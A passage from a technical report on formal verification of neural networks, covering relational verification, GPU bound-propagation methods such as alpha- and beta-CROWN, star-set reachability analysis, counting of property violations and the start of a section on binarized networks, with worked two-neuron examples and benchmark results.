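Some properties relate two runs of a network. Under monotonicity, for example, a credit score should never fall because the applicant's income rises. Global robustness requires that any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in a region, have outputs that differ by at most δ. One can also ask whether a compressed network's outputs stay close to the original's on every input.

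One can put the two networks side by side, as in Reluplex's global robustness check, and subtract their outputs to get an ordinary branch-and-bound query. But the relaxation can be very loose, because it treats them almost as if they were unrelated.

Suppose we want to verify that raising x1 never lowers the output of the two-neuron network. Let y be the output for (x1, x2) and y′ the output for (x1′, x2), with x1′ ≥ x1. The property is then y − y′ ≤ 0. With a triangle relaxation for each of the four ReLUs, the linear program gives an upper bound of 2 on y − y′. It reaches this bound at y = 2 and y′ = 0 when both inputs are (0, 0), although the network gives the same output for equal inputs.

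Following the differences between the copies works better. For the first neuron, z1 − z1′ = x1 − x1′, which is never positive. ReLU is nondecreasing, so a1 − a1′ is never positive either. The same holds for the second neuron, so y − y′ ≤ 0, and the verifier has proved the property without splitting.

In deeper networks the sign of a difference z − z′ is often unknown, and the verifier can split on it. SABRE, the tool in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, considers z ≤ z′ and z ≥ z′ separately. In each case, a − a′ lies between zero and z − z′. These bounds are tighter than those without the split, but they are still not exact even after the verifier has fixed the sign of every difference, so SABRE is incomplete. A verifier could restore completeness by also splitting individual neurons in both copies.

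Despite this, SABRE often solves more. On global robustness queries for ACAS Xu, it proved 67 that could not be proved without splitting, while the better of two methods that split individual neurons proved 12. SABRE still proved 44 when it picked the differences to split at random. On a fully connected MNIST network, SABRE proved 54, or 44 with random picks, and the better neuron-splitting method proved 27. On these two benchmarks, the kind of split mattered more than the rule for choosing among splits. This was not the case on CIFAR, as described earlier.

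## Fast bounds on GPUs and the α,β-CROWN verifier

Branch-and-bound verifiers spend most of their time computing bounds. A verifier can bound each subproblem with a linear program, or it can use bound propagation, which usually gives looser bounds but takes only a few matrix multiplications. Looser bounds lead to more subproblems, but a graphics processor (GPU) can propagate bounds for hundreds of subproblems at once.

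*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports figures for both approaches on Base, a CIFAR-10 network with 3,172 ReLUs. An LP-based verifier took 2,368 seconds per query on average and bounded 1,021 subproblems, or one every 2.3 seconds. The paper's GPU verifier, which chose splits by the same rule, took 226 seconds and bounded 509,609 subproblems, or about 2,250 per second. The LP figures come from an earlier publication, so the speed ratio of 5,000 to 1 is only approximate.

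Each extra level of splits at most doubles the number of subproblems. A bound that is 5,000 times faster to compute can therefore make up for about twelve extra levels. If the fast bound is so loose that it needs twenty, the LP is still the better choice.

### Going backwards through the network

Most GPU verifiers use some form of CROWN, a bound propagation method from 2018. To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN works backwards from the last layer:

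1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values a.
2. Replace each a by a linear expression in z. If the neuron is always on, this is z, and if it is always off, it is 0. If the neuron is unstable, use the upper line of the triangle where its weight is positive and a lower line where its weight is negative.
3. Replace each z by the weighted sum that defines it. The expression now depends on the layer before.
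4. Repeat until only the inputs remain, then set each input to the end of its range that makes the expression largest.

For the two-neuron network, these steps repeat the calculation from the first section and give y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound as the linear program. The same procedure, applied to each neuron instead of the output, gives its pre-activation bounds l and u.

### The slope α

The triangle has two lower sides, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. A linear program can use both at once, but CROWN has to replace a by a single line. Any line

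a ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1,

is valid, because it is a weighted average of the two sides.

The choice of α can matter a lot. Take the expression a1 − z1/2, which equals |z1|/2 and so is never negative. Since z1 lies between −2 and 2, the lower line gives

a1 − z1/2 ≥ (α − 1/2)·z1 ≥ −2·|α − 1/2|.

With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is −1, and with α = 1/2 it is 0, which is exact.

A large network has thousands of these slopes, and the best value for each depends on the others. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) finds good values by gradient steps, much as in training a network. Each step computes how the bound changes with each α, moves every α a little in the direction that improves the bound, and resets any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. This method is known as α-CROWN. The paper's verifier takes 100 steps for the first bound and up to 10 for each later subproblem.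 It can stop after any step because every α in the range gives a correct bound.

α-CROWN's bound can even be tighter than the linear program's. A linear program needs fixed numbers l and u for each triangle, because its constraints would not be linear if l and u were variables. In α-CROWN, the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, so the gradient steps can shrink the triangles while improving the final bound. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, α-CROWN starts with a much looser bound than the linear program but soon reaches a tighter one. A new linear program built with the improved l and u gives a slightly tighter bound still.

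GPUs suit this method because all subproblems of a query share the same weights and differ only in their bounds and fixed neurons. The verifier can batch a few hundred subproblems and process them together at each layer. LP solvers are hard to run in parallel on a GPU because they take a different sequence of steps on each problem.

Xu and colleagues tested the gradient steps and the batching separately. These are average times per query on Base and on Deep, a network with more layers and 3,756 ReLUs:

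| Version | Base, easy queries | Base, hard queries | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 522 s | 2,875 s | 2,855 s |
| Batching, without optimising α | 587 s | 3,014 s | 2,999 s |
| Optimising α, one subproblem at a time | 94 s | 1,384 s | 287 s |
| Both | 12 s | 634 s | 82 s |

Batching alone was slower than using linear programs, because the unoptimised bounds were so loose that extra splits hardly improved them. With good slopes, batching sped up the verifier by a further factor of two to eight. The verifier was also faster than the linear-programming baseline on a single processor core, so the GPU wasn't the only source of the speed-up.

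### Split constraints and β

When a verifier fixes neuron 1 off, plain bound propagation replaces a1 by 0. The split also requires z1 ≤ 0, which rules out part of the input box, but CROWN still maximises over the whole box in its last step.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same two neurons as the network in this report's first section. Propagation bounds x1 + x2 by −2 and 2 and ignores a split such as x1 − x2 ≥ 0. These bounds are still exact under that split, since the corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1) both satisfy it, but ignoring a split can make other bounds loose. For example, if the backward pass ends with 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 in a subproblem where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the maximum over the whole box is 2, at (1, 1), which the split excludes. The true maximum in the subproblem is 1, at (1, −1).

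A Lagrange multiplier brings the constraint back. Choose any β ≥ 0 and subtract β(x1 + x2). Since x1 + x2 is never positive in this subproblem, the expression can only grow or stay the same:

1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ (1.5 − β)·x1 + (0.5 − β)·x2 ≤ |1.5 − β| + |0.5 − β|.

The last step again maximises over the whole box, which is easy.

| β | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
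| 2 | 2 |

With β = 0 the method is plain CROWN. Any β from 0.5 to 1.5 gives the exact maximum, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser. In a deeper network, the verifier adds −βz for an "off" neuron or +βz for an "on" neuron when the backward pass reaches that neuron's layer, then continues the pass as before. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN method optimises all the β values together with the slopes α.

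The multipliers also make the search complete, because they close the gap that plain propagation can leave even after every neuron is fixed. Xu and colleagues give an example with two neurons that both take the input x, which lies between −1 and 1. The output is f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, and the property to verify is f ≥ 0. With the first neuron off and the second on, propagation reduces f to −x and gives a minimum of −1. Only x = 0 fits that pattern, but propagation still minimizes over the whole interval, and there are no neurons left to split.

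Their verifier therefore fell back on linear programs, for example when the list of open subproblems reached 12,000. β-CROWN doesn't need this fallback. Here, a multiplier of 1 on the constraint x ≤ 0 cancels −x and gives the exact minimum of 0.

If the splits contradict each other, the bound can improve without limit. For example, neurons that compute x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5 can't both be on, because their values add up to −1. Giving both constraints the same multiplier β lowers any upper bound by β, so a large enough β proves any property for that empty subproblem.

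### The link to linear programming

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the original. If the original maximizes a quantity, every valid solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the maximum, and the best dual solution gives the maximum itself.

Wang and colleagues proved that α and β correspond to dual variables of the triangle LP with split constraints. If l and u are fixed, the best α and β give exactly the LP's bound. β-CROWN therefore solves the same problem as an LP solver, but it can stop early with a bound that is correct and often good enough. It can also get a tighter bound than that LP by improving l and u as it runs.

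The gains over α-CROWN were large. These are averages over 100 queries per network, with a limit of one hour per query:

| Verifier | Base: time | Base: subproblems | Base: timeouts | Deep: time | Deep: subproblems | Deep: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, BaBSR splits | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| α-CROWN, BaBSR splits | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
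| β-CROWN, BaBSR splits | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, filtered smart branching | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

On Deep, β-CROWN needed a twelfth as many subproblems as α-CROWN, and fewer than the LP-based verifier, which timed out on many queries. β-CROWN's advantage there came from better bounds as well as speed. On Base, β-CROWN processed far more subproblems than either of the others, partly because it could handle more within the hour.

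### Splitting or relaxing neurons together

Relaxing several neurons jointly, as described in the first section, is another way to tighten bounds. β-CROWN relaxes each neuron separately, so the convex relaxation barrier applies to each of its subproblems. But splitting a neuron removes its relaxation, and a fast verifier can make a great many splits.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches by stopping β-CROWN early and counting how many of 1,000 images it had proved robust. Singh and colleagues developed kPoly, and PRIMA is a later multi-neuron method. The last column is an upper limit on the number of robust images, since attacks had found counterexamples for the rest.

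| Network | CROWN | kPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 16.0% | 44.1% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 15.8% | 34.7% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 42.1% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |

On ConvSmall, β-CROWN took 7 seconds per image, compared with 42 for PRIMA and 477 for kPoly. The first row reflects mixed-integer programming as well as splitting, because for these small fully connected networks Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget using it to compute some of the pre-activation bounds. They found that this helped, and α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

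### Cutting planes inside bound propagation

Joint relaxations can also be combined with splitting. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first bound propagation method that accepts arbitrary cuts like those in MILP solvers. It takes its cuts from an MILP solver, and its bounds are correct as long as the cuts are valid.

A cut can enter the calculation through a multiplier, just as a split does. The joint inequality from the first section, 2·a1 + 2·a2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2, is a cut for the two-neuron network. With a multiplier γ between 0 and 1/2,

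y ≤ a1 + a2 + γ(2 − 2·a1 − 2·a2 + z1 + z2) ≤ x1 + 2 − 2γ ≤ 3 − 2γ.

At γ = 0 this gives the old bound of 3. At γ = 1/2 it gives 2, the exact maximum, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without a split.

A mixed-integer solver can be slow to produce cuts for a large network. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which derives them from subproblems that the search has already proved. Suppose the verifier has proved the part of the query where neuron 5 is on, neuron 17 is off and neuron 200 is on. As in clause learning, no counterexample can then have all three states. With the on/off variables d of the mixed-integer encoding, this becomes

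(1 − d5) + d17 + (1 − d200) ≥ 1.

This inequality can tighten a relaxation earlier than a learned clause, which fixes a neuron only once all the others in the clause are in the forbidden states. For example, the inequality excludes the fractional values d5 = d200 = 0.75 and d17 = 0.25, because the left side is then only 0.75. BICCOS solved benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team lists both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among the components of its 2026 entry. Another component, GenBaB, extends branch-and-bound to smooth activation functions.

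### Clipping the input region

The backward pass produces a linear expression in the inputs, and most verifiers keep only its maximum. *Clip-and-Verify* also uses the expression to discard inputs that can't be counterexamples.

For the two-neuron network, the backward pass gives y ≤ x1 + 2. An input with y above 2.5 must therefore have x1 above 0.5, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the square. In the remaining strip, z1 and z2 both lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line of each triangle becomes a ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4. The new bound is

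y ≤ 0.8·(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without a split, a cut or a linear program.

Some constraints exclude many inputs without shrinking the box. For example, the split x1 + x2 ≤ 0 removes half the square, but x1 and x2 can each still take any value from −1 to 1. A second algorithm in Clip-and-Verify therefore uses linear constraints to tighten l and u directly. Both algorithms run on the GPU without an external solver.

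The α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify in 2025. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team states that the method more than halved both the problem size and the total running time on neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system settles into a desired state. This result covers only one kind of problem, which suits the method because such systems often have few inputs.

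### Relaxing only a few neurons together

In 2026, Shmuel and Katz returned to multi-neuron relaxations with a method that applies them to only two or three neurons at a time. It chooses the neurons with a score adapted from a splitting rule, on the grounds that a neuron worth splitting also has too loose a relaxation. Two neurons need 4 joint inequalities and three need 20. To tighten an inequality, the method bounds it separately for each on/off combination of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest bound, which holds for every combination.

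They built the method into Marabou rather than a GPU verifier, and used it only before the first split. With a limit of almost four hours per query, the results on 344 robustness queries were:

| Marabou with | Solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| single-neuron bounds | 202 | 751 s |
| joint bounds for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

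Of the 99 additional queries, 65 came from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons. Many easy queries took longer because the method computed joint bounds when single-neuron bounds would have been enough. Choosing only a few neurons for joint bounds is a good compromise on these networks, but not always the best option. On one network with products and a softmax, joint bounds for nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries, while the selective version solved 29. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would also help α,β-CROWN, which can make many more splits in the same time.

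### Other GPU designs

Bunel and colleagues developed another GPU method in 2020, at about the same time as α-CROWN. It splits the network into layers, solves each layer's problem with a formula, and uses multipliers to make neighbouring layers agree. According to Xu and colleagues, it typically needs hundreds of iterations per subproblem. Its successor, BaDNB, uses filtered smart branching and averaged 309 seconds on Base, while β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds with the same splitting rule.

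CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, push sets forwards through the network instead of linear expressions backwards. Both use zonotopes, which are sets of the form

centre + e1·g1 + e2·g2 + …, with every e between −1 and 1.

Each vector g is one direction in which the set extends. Neurons that depend on the same input share the same e, so a zonotope preserves relations between them that interval arithmetic loses. Each unstable ReLU adds a new e for its relaxation error.

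The usual zonotope relaxation encloses a ReLU between two parallel lines, which are z/2 and z/2 + 1 for a neuron in the example. The upper bound on y is again 3, but the lower bound is −1, the same as CROWN gives with α fixed at 1/2. With α = 0, CROWN would find the exact minimum of 0.

CORA processes zonotopes in batches on the GPU and splits inputs and neurons at the same time. It also repeatedly narrows the region that could contain unsafe inputs, much as clipping does. PyRAT combines several kinds of zonotope and accounts for rounding errors in its bounds. It splits inputs on small problems, and on larger ReLU networks it splits neurons and computes bounds on a GPU. PyRAT's team chose the machine without a GPU for the 2025 competition and still finished third, so a verifier can be competitive without one. In 2026 the team switched to a GPU machine, which most other entrants also used.

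GPU branch-and-bound is now also used to verify networks that control physical systems. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) chain the controller and a linear approximation of the system over several time steps into one graph. Their tool, CLIPPER, uses a splitting rule to choose between splitting a neuron and refining the approximation, then bounds the resulting subproblems in parallel.

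### Memory limits

GPU memory limits how many subproblems a verifier can process at once. Xu and colleagues used batches of 400 subproblems for the Base network, and 200 for Deep and for Wide, which has 6,244 ReLUs. They also limited the number of open subproblems to 12,000 because of memory.

Recomputing l and u for every neuron takes an especially large amount of memory. If two neighbouring layers have 10,000 neurons each, the backward pass for the second layer needs a table of 10,000 × 10,000 coefficients, or about 0.4 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. If a GPU with 24 gigabytes stored every table in full, it could process at most 60 subproblems at once, because each needs its own table. A verifier can use less memory by leaving out the many zeros in convolutional layers and skipping neurons that are already stable.

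The slopes and multipliers also take up memory. If every neuron had its own set for computing l and u, their number would grow with the square of the network's width. Wang and colleagues use one set for all neurons in a layer, so the number grows only in proportion to the width, but the bounds are somewhat looser.

The 2026 competition offered entrants a GPU with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory, or a machine with 64 processor cores, 256 gigabytes of RAM and no GPU. Ten of the thirteen entrants chose the 24-gigabyte GPU. In 2021, Wang and colleagues wrote that all branch-and-bound verifiers, including their own, were still limited to networks far smaller than those used for ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs.

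## Computing the whole output set and counting violations

A branch-and-bound verifier returns a verdict and at most one counterexample. An engineer may also want to know every output a controller can produce, or how many inputs violate a property that does not hold.

A network's reachable set is the set of all outputs it produces for inputs in X. For a ReLU network, a verifier can compute this set exactly by passing polytopes through the layers. A linear layer turns a polytope into another polytope. At a ReLU, the verifier cuts the polytope where the neuron's value changes sign, leaves the positive part as it is, and flattens the negative part by setting that coordinate to zero. After the last layer, the pieces together form the reachable set, and the property holds if none of them contains an unsafe output. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU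 Activations* (2017) is an early example of this approach.

The difficulty is how to store the polytopes. If the verifier stores each one as a list of inequalities, a cut only adds one more, but there is no known efficient way to pass the list through a general linear layer in high dimensions. Converting the inequalities to corners and back is slow, since a box in 50 dimensions has 100 inequalities and about 10^15 corners.

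### Star sets

In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, solved this problem with star sets. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vm, and linear constraints on the coefficients α:

c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, for all α with Cα ≤ d.

If the constraints only keep each α between −1 and 1, this is a zonotope. With general constraints it can represent any bounded polytope.

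A linear layer with weights W and constants b changes the centre to Wc + b and each basis vector v to Wv, and the constraints stay the same. A cut such as z1 ≥ 0 adds one inequality in α and does not change the centre or basis. Flattening a coordinate sets it to zero in the centre and in every basis vector. The verifier needs linear programs only to find a neuron's range or to check whether a star is empty. These programs stay small because the number of coefficients never grows. An ACAS Xu network has five coefficients, one per input.

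For the two-neuron network, the input square is a star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients between −1 and 1, so α1 = x1 and α2 = x2. The first layer changes the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which turns the square into a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The cuts at z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 then divide it into four stars:

| Neurons 1 and 2 | Inputs | Values of (a1, a2) | y |
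|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | α1 ≥ \|α2\| | triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 0 to 2 |
| on, off | α2 ≥ \|α1\| | line from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 0 to 2 |
| off, on | −α2 ≥ \|α1\| | line from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 0 to 2 |
| off, off | −α1 ≥ \|α2\| | the point (0, 0) | 0 |

The four triangles of inputs together produce exactly the outputs from 0 to 2. This proves y ≤ 2.5 and answers any other question about the range of y on the square without another run.

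Tran and colleagues also describe an over-approximate version that keeps a single star and never cuts it. This version gives each unstable neuron a new coefficient, constrained by the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. For the example, it returns the outputs from 0 to 3.

### How many pieces there are

A network with N neurons can produce up to 2^N stars, but the verifier keeps only those that contain at least one input. *SyReNN* (2021) likewise says its algorithm considers only activation patterns that can occur, while an earlier exact method listed every combination of signs at each layer.

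The number of inputs limits how many patterns can occur. The 50 neurons in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network cut the five-dimensional input space along 50 hyperplanes, which create at most about 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than 2^50. With 784 inputs, 50 hyperplanes can create all 2^50. *SyReNN* cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that in randomly initialised networks, the expected number of pieces grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Trained networks may behave differently.

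Tran and colleagues compared several methods on 17 ACAS Xu queries, all of which hold:

| Method | Processor cores | Proven | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 42 to 5,986 |
| exact, with polytopes as inequalities | 90 | 10 | 233 to 2,759 |
| exact, with stars | 90 | 17 | 6 to 1,481 |
| over-approximate star | 1 | 14 | 5.5 to 14 |
| DeepPoly (linear bounds) | 1 | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 |
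| zonotopes | 1 | 5 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

The exact star method was about 19 times as fast as Reluplex on average, but it used 90 cores. On one query, its reported single-core time was 790 seconds, compared with 653 for Reluplex. So the speed-up came largely from parallel computing, which works well here because the verifier can process each star independently. The advantage over polytopes stored as inequalities is more convincing, since both methods ran on 90 cores.

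For that query, the reachable set consisted of only 421 stars, although the network has 2^300 conceivable patterns. Image networks were much harder. On a digit classifier with 140 neurons, the exact method proved robustness for one image up to ε = 0.0058 and ran out of memory beyond that. It timed out after an hour on four larger digit classifiers. The over-approximate star method handled all five, but for the smallest it proved robustness only up to ε = 0.0048.

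### Recovering every counterexample

The coefficients keep their meaning from the first layer to the last, so in the example α1 is still x1 at the output. To find the exact set of inputs that violate a property, the verifier adds the condition for an unsafe output to the constraints of each final star, then combines these constraints with the centre and basis of the original input set.

Tran and colleagues tried this on the network with 421 stars, using a property they knew to be false. Sixty of the stars reached unsafe outputs, and computing the complete set of counterexamples from them took about a second. Computing the reachable set took 95% of the time on average in their ACAS Xu runs.

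### Following one path at a time

Tran and colleagues processed all the stars in one layer before moving to the next. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a verifier that follows one star at a time through the network. When a neuron splits the star, the verifier puts one half on a waiting list and continues with the other until it reaches the output. Each path corresponds to one activation pattern that actually occurs.

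With a limit of ten minutes per query, the layer-by-layer order solved about 90 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and the path-by-path order solved about 120. Most of the gain came from violated properties, where the search can stop at the first unsafe output. The path-by-path order also needs less memory for the waiting list. With further optimisations, Bak and colleagues solved all 180 queries in under ten minutes each on a laptop.

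The verifier nnenum, from Stony Brook University, is based on path enumeration. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes how nnenum combines path enumeration with three types of zonotope and over-approximate stars. Zonotopes are looser than stars, but finding a neuron's range with a zonotope takes only a simple sum, while finding it with a star requires linear programs. If an over-approximation shows that a set can't reach an unsafe output, the verifier can drop that set without splitting it further, which makes path enumeration a form of branch-and-bound. Dropping sets this way saves a lot of work, but the verifier no longer computes the exact reachable set.

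In the 2026 competition, nnenum came eleventh of thirteen, according to Ladner and colleagues. It ran without a GPU and entered only 12 of the 24 main-track benchmarks. Vibecheck, also from Stony Brook, came second. It combines star sets with branch-and-bound on a GPU.

### From images to NNV3 and n2v

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) adapts star sets to image networks. In an ImageStar, the centre and basis vectors are images, so the verifier can apply a convolution directly to each of them. This avoids writing the convolution as a matrix, which would have 614,656 entries for a convolution with nine weights on a 28 × 28 image. The ReLU step still goes through the pixels one by one and can produce 2^N ImageStars for N pixels, so there is also an over-approximate version. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear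 Activation* (2023) extends the star method to other activation functions made of linear pieces.

Vanderbilt University's NNV, a MATLAB tool, has used star sets since its first release. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which adds star sets for video, graph neural networks and uncertain weights. In the star sets for uncertain weights, the basis vectors represent possible changes to the weights. When every weight in one layer of a digit classifier could change by 0.2% of the layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit weights, NNV3 proved that the class stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved this for 13. On a classifier for four-frame videos of digits, NNV3 proved 7 of 10 queries. NNV3 doesn't yet support attention layers, which transformers need.

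NNV3's exact mode is still slow. Tumlin and colleagues ran it on 40 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 15 minutes, and it timed out on 17. The over-approximate star averaged under a second per query and proved 19 properties, two more than the exact mode. Bak and colleagues had solved all the queries for the same kinds of property in 2020, also by enumerating stars, so the timeouts are probably due more to NNV3's implementation than to star sets.

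In the competition, NNV uses the exact mode only as a last resort, after a search for counterexamples and two over-approximations. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV came fifth in 2026. Its open-source Python successor, n2v, entered for the first time and came eighth.

### The share of inputs that violate a property

On the two-neuron network, the properties y ≤ 1.99 and y ≤ 1 are both false, but an ordinary verifier doesn't show how different they are. About 0.25% of the input square violates y ≤ 1.99. For y ≤ 1, the four stars give the violating area:

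| Neurons 1 and 2 | Violating inputs | Area |
|---|---|---|
| on, on | x1 > 1/2 | 0.75 |
| on, off | x1 + x2 > 1 | 0.25 |
| off, on | x1 − x2 > 1 | 0.25 |
| off, off | none | 0 |

The total is 1.25 out of 4, or 31.25%.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues call this share the violation rate in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023). They restrict the inputs to a finite grid so that the number of violations is finite, and define #DNN-Verification as the problem of computing that number exactly. One can use the rate to rank networks that all violate a property, or try to reduce it in training. It equals the probability of a violation only if all inputs are equally likely, which is hardly true of encounters between aircraft, for example.

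Marzari and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-complete. The class #P is the counting version of NP and asks how many certificates exist, not just whether there is one. The network built from a 3-SAT formula in the second section shows why counting is so hard. Its output is zero exactly at the formula's solutions, so counting the inputs with output zero means counting the solutions. (Marzari and colleagues rely on the original reduction by Katz and colleagues, but the repaired one supports the same conclusion.)

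### Exact counts by halving

Marzari and colleagues' exact algorithm works with any complete verifier. It uses the verifier to check whether the region contains both inputs that violate the property and inputs that satisfy it. If so, it halves the region and repeats the check on each half. Otherwise the violation rate there is 0% or 100%. In their small example, the algorithm found 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, or 87.7%.

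For the property y ≤ 1 on the two-neuron network, the left half of the square contains no violations. The right half consists of eight squares with side 1/2. Ignoring edges, which have no area, four of these violate the property everywhere, two satisfy it everywhere, and two are undecided because a diagonal boundary runs through them. At this point the violation rate must be between 25% and 37.5%.

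Further halving narrows the range, but the squares never fit the diagonals exactly. When the squares have sides of 1/128, 128 of them remain undecided, and the uncertainty is about 0.2 percentage points. With five inputs, the boundary could pass through hundreds of millions of boxes of that size. Marzari and colleagues found that exact counting is infeasible even for moderately large networks.

### Enclosing the violating region

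A verifier can also bound the violating region without computing its entire boundary exactly. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into it, and preimage approximation looks for simpler regions that lie inside the preimage or contain it. Bound propagation helps because it produces bounds that are linear functions of the input.

The lower line a ≥ z, used for both neurons, gives y ≥ 2·x1, so every input in the inner region x1 > 1/2 violates y ≤ 1. The joint relaxation from the first section gives y ≤ 1 + x1, so every violation lies in the outer region x1 > 0. The violation rate is therefore between 25% and 50%. Using a ≥ 0 for one neuron or the other adds the corner regions x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 − x2 > 1 to the inner region, which then matches the violating region exactly. On larger networks, the verifier usually has to split the query to bring the inner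 and outer regions closer together.

These bounds on the region are certain, but its exact size can be hard to compute, because computing the volume of a polytope exactly is #P-hard when the number of dimensions can grow. The same problem arises with the complete counterexample set from exact stars. With many inputs, one usually has to estimate the volume by sampling.

### Estimates that are probably right

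The simplest way to estimate the violation rate is to run the network on random inputs. About 26,500 inputs are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network. But if only one input in a million violates the property, a sample of that size will probably contain no violation.

CountingProVe, the approximate method by Marzari and colleagues, combines sampling with exact counting to produce a lower bound on the violation rate:

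1. Try the exact count with a time limit.
2. If it runs out of time, sample some violations and split the region at their median in one coordinate, so that each half contains about as many.
3. Keep one half at random and try the exact count again.
4. When the exact count succeeds after s splits, multiply the number of violations by 2^s and divide it by a safety factor 2^β.

CountingProVe repeats this t times and keeps the smallest result.

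Since each half is equally likely to be kept, 2^s times the final count equals the true number on average, even if the splits are uneven. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this estimate is at least 2^β times the true number is at most 2^(−β). The final lower bound is too high only if this happens in all t independent runs, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.1 and t = 70, that probability is below 1%, and the safety factor lowers the bound by only about 7%.

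Uneven splits make the bound less useful, though still valid. In the example, splitting at x1 = 0 gives an estimate of either 0% or 62.5% before the safety factor, so the smallest of several runs is almost certainly 0%. Splitting at x2 = 0, the median, gives 31.25% for either half. Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe on ACAS Xu and report that it needs far less computation than the exact count. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same definition of the counting problem to networks trained by reinforcement learning.

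The idea of repeatedly halving a set and counting what is left comes from methods for counting the solutions of logical formulas. In 2019, Baluta and colleagues applied such methods to neural networks with their tool NPAQ, which handles binarized networks. The weights and activations of these networks take only two values, so a logical formula can represent them exactly. A program called an approximate model counter adds random conditions that each remove about half of the solutions, counts the rest and scales the number back up. The user chooses ε and δ, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and a true count of 1,000, for example, the estimate would normally lie between 909 and 1,100. This bounds the error in both directions, whereas CountingProVe gives only a lower bound. However, NPAQ's counts don't carry over to ordinary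 networks because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, binarizing a network generally changes which inputs violate a property.

NNV3 and n2v also offer a statistical mode for networks that are too large for sound analysis. NNV3 trains a simpler model to approximate the network, measures the model's errors on random inputs, and enlarges the model's output set to allow for them. Tumlin and colleagues tested this mode on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. NNV3 returned "unsat" for three queries in about two minutes each, using 9,230 random inputs per query to measure the errors. This guarantees, with at least 99.9% confidence, that the output for a new random input lies in the computed set with a probability of at least 99.9%.

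An "unsat" from this mode therefore does not prove the property. On the two-neuron network, only about 0.025% of the inputs violate y ≤ 1.999. A set that omits the outputs of all these inputs would still meet the 99.9% requirement, so the tool could report "unsat" for a false property.

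## Binarized, quantized and smooth networks

Nearly every complete method described so far relies on a ReLU network being linear once the verifier has fixed each neuron as on or off. However, small devices often run networks that use one-bit or eight-bit numbers, and transformers contain smooth functions and products that no finite number of splits can make linear.

### A binarized neuron is a count

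In a binarized network, the weights are +1 or −1, and each hidden neuron outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of its weighted sum. Such networks need little memory and energy, and a verifier can translate them into a purely Boolean formula for a SAT solver. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues published what they describe as the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Cheng and colleagues independently developed one in the same year.

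Take a neuron with three inputs and weights +1, −1 and +1. Before the sign function, most binarized networks apply batch normalization, which rescales and shifts the sum by constants learned in training. All these constants merge into one threshold, so the neuron might output +1 exactly when

x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0.4.

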